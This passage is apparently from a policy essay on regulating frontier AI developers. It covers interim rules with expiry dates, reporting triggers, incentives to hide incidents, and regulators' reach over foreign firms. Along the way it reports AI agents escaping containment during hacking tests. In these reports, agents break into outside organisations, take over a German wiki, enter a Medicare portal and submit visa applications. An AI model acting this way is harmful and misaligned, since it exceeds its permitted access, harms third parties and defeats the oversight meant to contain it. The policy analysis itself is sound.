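The other triggers would have applied later, if at all. The California lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, but a regulator would have needed internal records to establish that in July. METR (2026) published an outside investigation on 26 August by two of its staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions that METR points out. The investigation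 focused on 7 to 13 July, so a regulator would need to examine May and June separately to understand the missed warnings.

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July and all training and use of the main model by 25 July. A restriction order at that point would mostly have required what the company was already doing. An interim rule for all developers would have been more useful, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. The rule could have required developers to prove that their containment worked before running hacking tests with the safeguards off.

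### Rules that expire

Even a good rule may take effect too late. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double three times during a twelve-month procedure, so a rule written for models that can do two hours' work would take effect when they can do sixteen hours' work.

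| Procedure | Months | Growth if tasks double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's deadline for a draft in 2014 | 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| FERC's 2014 order to final approval | 8.5 | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| A twelve-month code procedure | 12 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Australia's first five online codes | 20 | 32 times | 5.7 times |
| Australia's two online safety standards | 32 | 256 times | 16 times |

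On Anthropic's estimate, the length of task that models can do would double three times between the yearly framework reviews that California and the EU's code require. The growth may slow, and a model that can do a task eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. Some rules, such as a duty to tell an organisation that a model has hacked it, also make as much sense for a strong model as for a weak one. But thresholds and tests are much more likely to go out of date.

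An interim rule would let a regulator act while it prepares a permanent one. It should have an expiry date, since the regulator will have written it quickly and heard few objections. Eight months would be almost enough time for a procedure like FERC's, and the regulator could renew the rule once if it published its reasons. Without a limit on renewals, officials might keep extending a hasty rule to avoid the work of writing a better one.

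Frameworks could have expiry dates too. For example, a framework might cover new models for only six months after its last review. A company that missed the date would have to keep the old safeguards for its existing models and couldn't release a more capable one. Delay would then cost the developer money, whereas Australia's phone companies probably saved money by delaying. The regulator might also cause the delay, so a company that submits its review on time should be free to continue while it waits for an answer.

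### Fixed triggers or judgement?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers a similar choice for the duties of AI developers, between principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, and rules, such as a requirement to run a particular test. Rules are easier to enforce, but they become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, watching closely how companies follow them, and adding more rules as regulators gain expertise.

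They would keep requirements for safety frameworks and capability tests abstract, because companies have most of the expertise and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate. But they would make duties to report information quite specific, since regulators know roughly what they need and companies have reasons to withhold it.

The same distinction works fairly well for triggers. A law can fix what counts as a reportable event, how soon the company must report it, and what happens if it refuses access. Deciding whether an amendment really weakens a framework, or whether a new capability makes it inadequate, takes judgement. But Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited access to information, which is a problem for discretion too, because officials can't judge a breach nobody has told them about. The case for fixed reporting rules is therefore stronger than the case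 for fixed remedies.

A company's report could also start a deadline for the regulator, as an alert from the scientific panel does for the EU's AI Office. If a company reported that a model had got past its containment, the regulator would have to publish within two weeks what it would do and why. It could delay publishing details that would help an attacker. The regulator should remain free to act before any trigger applies.

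### Will the regulator know enough, and act fairly?

Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If so, the first three steps suit a new regulator, because it can hire testers and make the company do the rewriting. Writing an interim rule requires more knowledge, and the regulator would have to keep the rule simple.

Australia plans to leave enforcement to its new regulator and technical work to the AI Safety Institute. In November, the Australian Computer Society asked where Australia would find people able to test models and investigate incidents. That question matters, but the more immediate problem in September was that the government's existing experts were among the last to hear. A 24-hour contact point that alerted them directly would be much cheaper than a new agency and could start sooner.

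Companies may also hide incidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. A standard would help, but even without one, a company can tell a website's owner that its agents have attacked the site.

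Penalties can give companies more reason to hide incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine for an incident is $10 million and a hidden incident has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered. Reporting then costs the company $10 million, while hiding costs it $2 million on average. The extra fine for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper. If the regulator instead cut the fine for a promptly reported incident to $2 million, even a small extra fine for concealment would be enough.

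The Australian review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This could discourage companies from reporting incidents unless the law limits how prosecutors may use those reports, and Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not address such limits. Protecting employees who go to the authorities would make hidden incidents more likely to come out.

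Political interference is harder to prevent. A government might restrict a company's model because the company had criticised it, or spare another company because it wanted that company's investment. Published grounds for intervention, written reasons and an early court hearing make retaliation harder. They do little to prevent favouritism, so it is also worth requiring the regulator to explain why it has not acted.

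Officials can also prefer silence for their own reasons. The tabled papers show a minister's staff asking whether OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach. The security chief of Services Australia planned to seek the company's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to secure the portal, but the same arrangement could protect a government from embarrassment. An independent regulator should receive the report at the same time as the minister and decide when to publish it.

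The last difficulty is that most frontier developers are abroad. OpenAI sent Kwon to the Australian hearing after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. Australia's proposed duties would apply to companies that want to operate there, so the regulator could threaten their access to the market. That threat works better for a public product than for an internal model. OpenAI never intended to sell the model that entered the Medicare portal, so it would have lost no Australian sales if the regulator had banned that model. The regulator would have had to threaten OpenAI's other products, and Australian businesses might need those more than OpenAI needed the Australian revenue.

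The American government has far more influence over these companies, and it may soon require reports. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force as saying that a developer is responsible when its product hacks a website. His group is considering mandatory reporting, among other options, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The benefit to other countries would depend on whether American officials passed on reports about foreign victims. Meanwhile, a smaller regulator could require companies to report attacks promptly as a condition of selling any AI product in its market, and fine a company's local business if the regulator learned about an attack from someone else.
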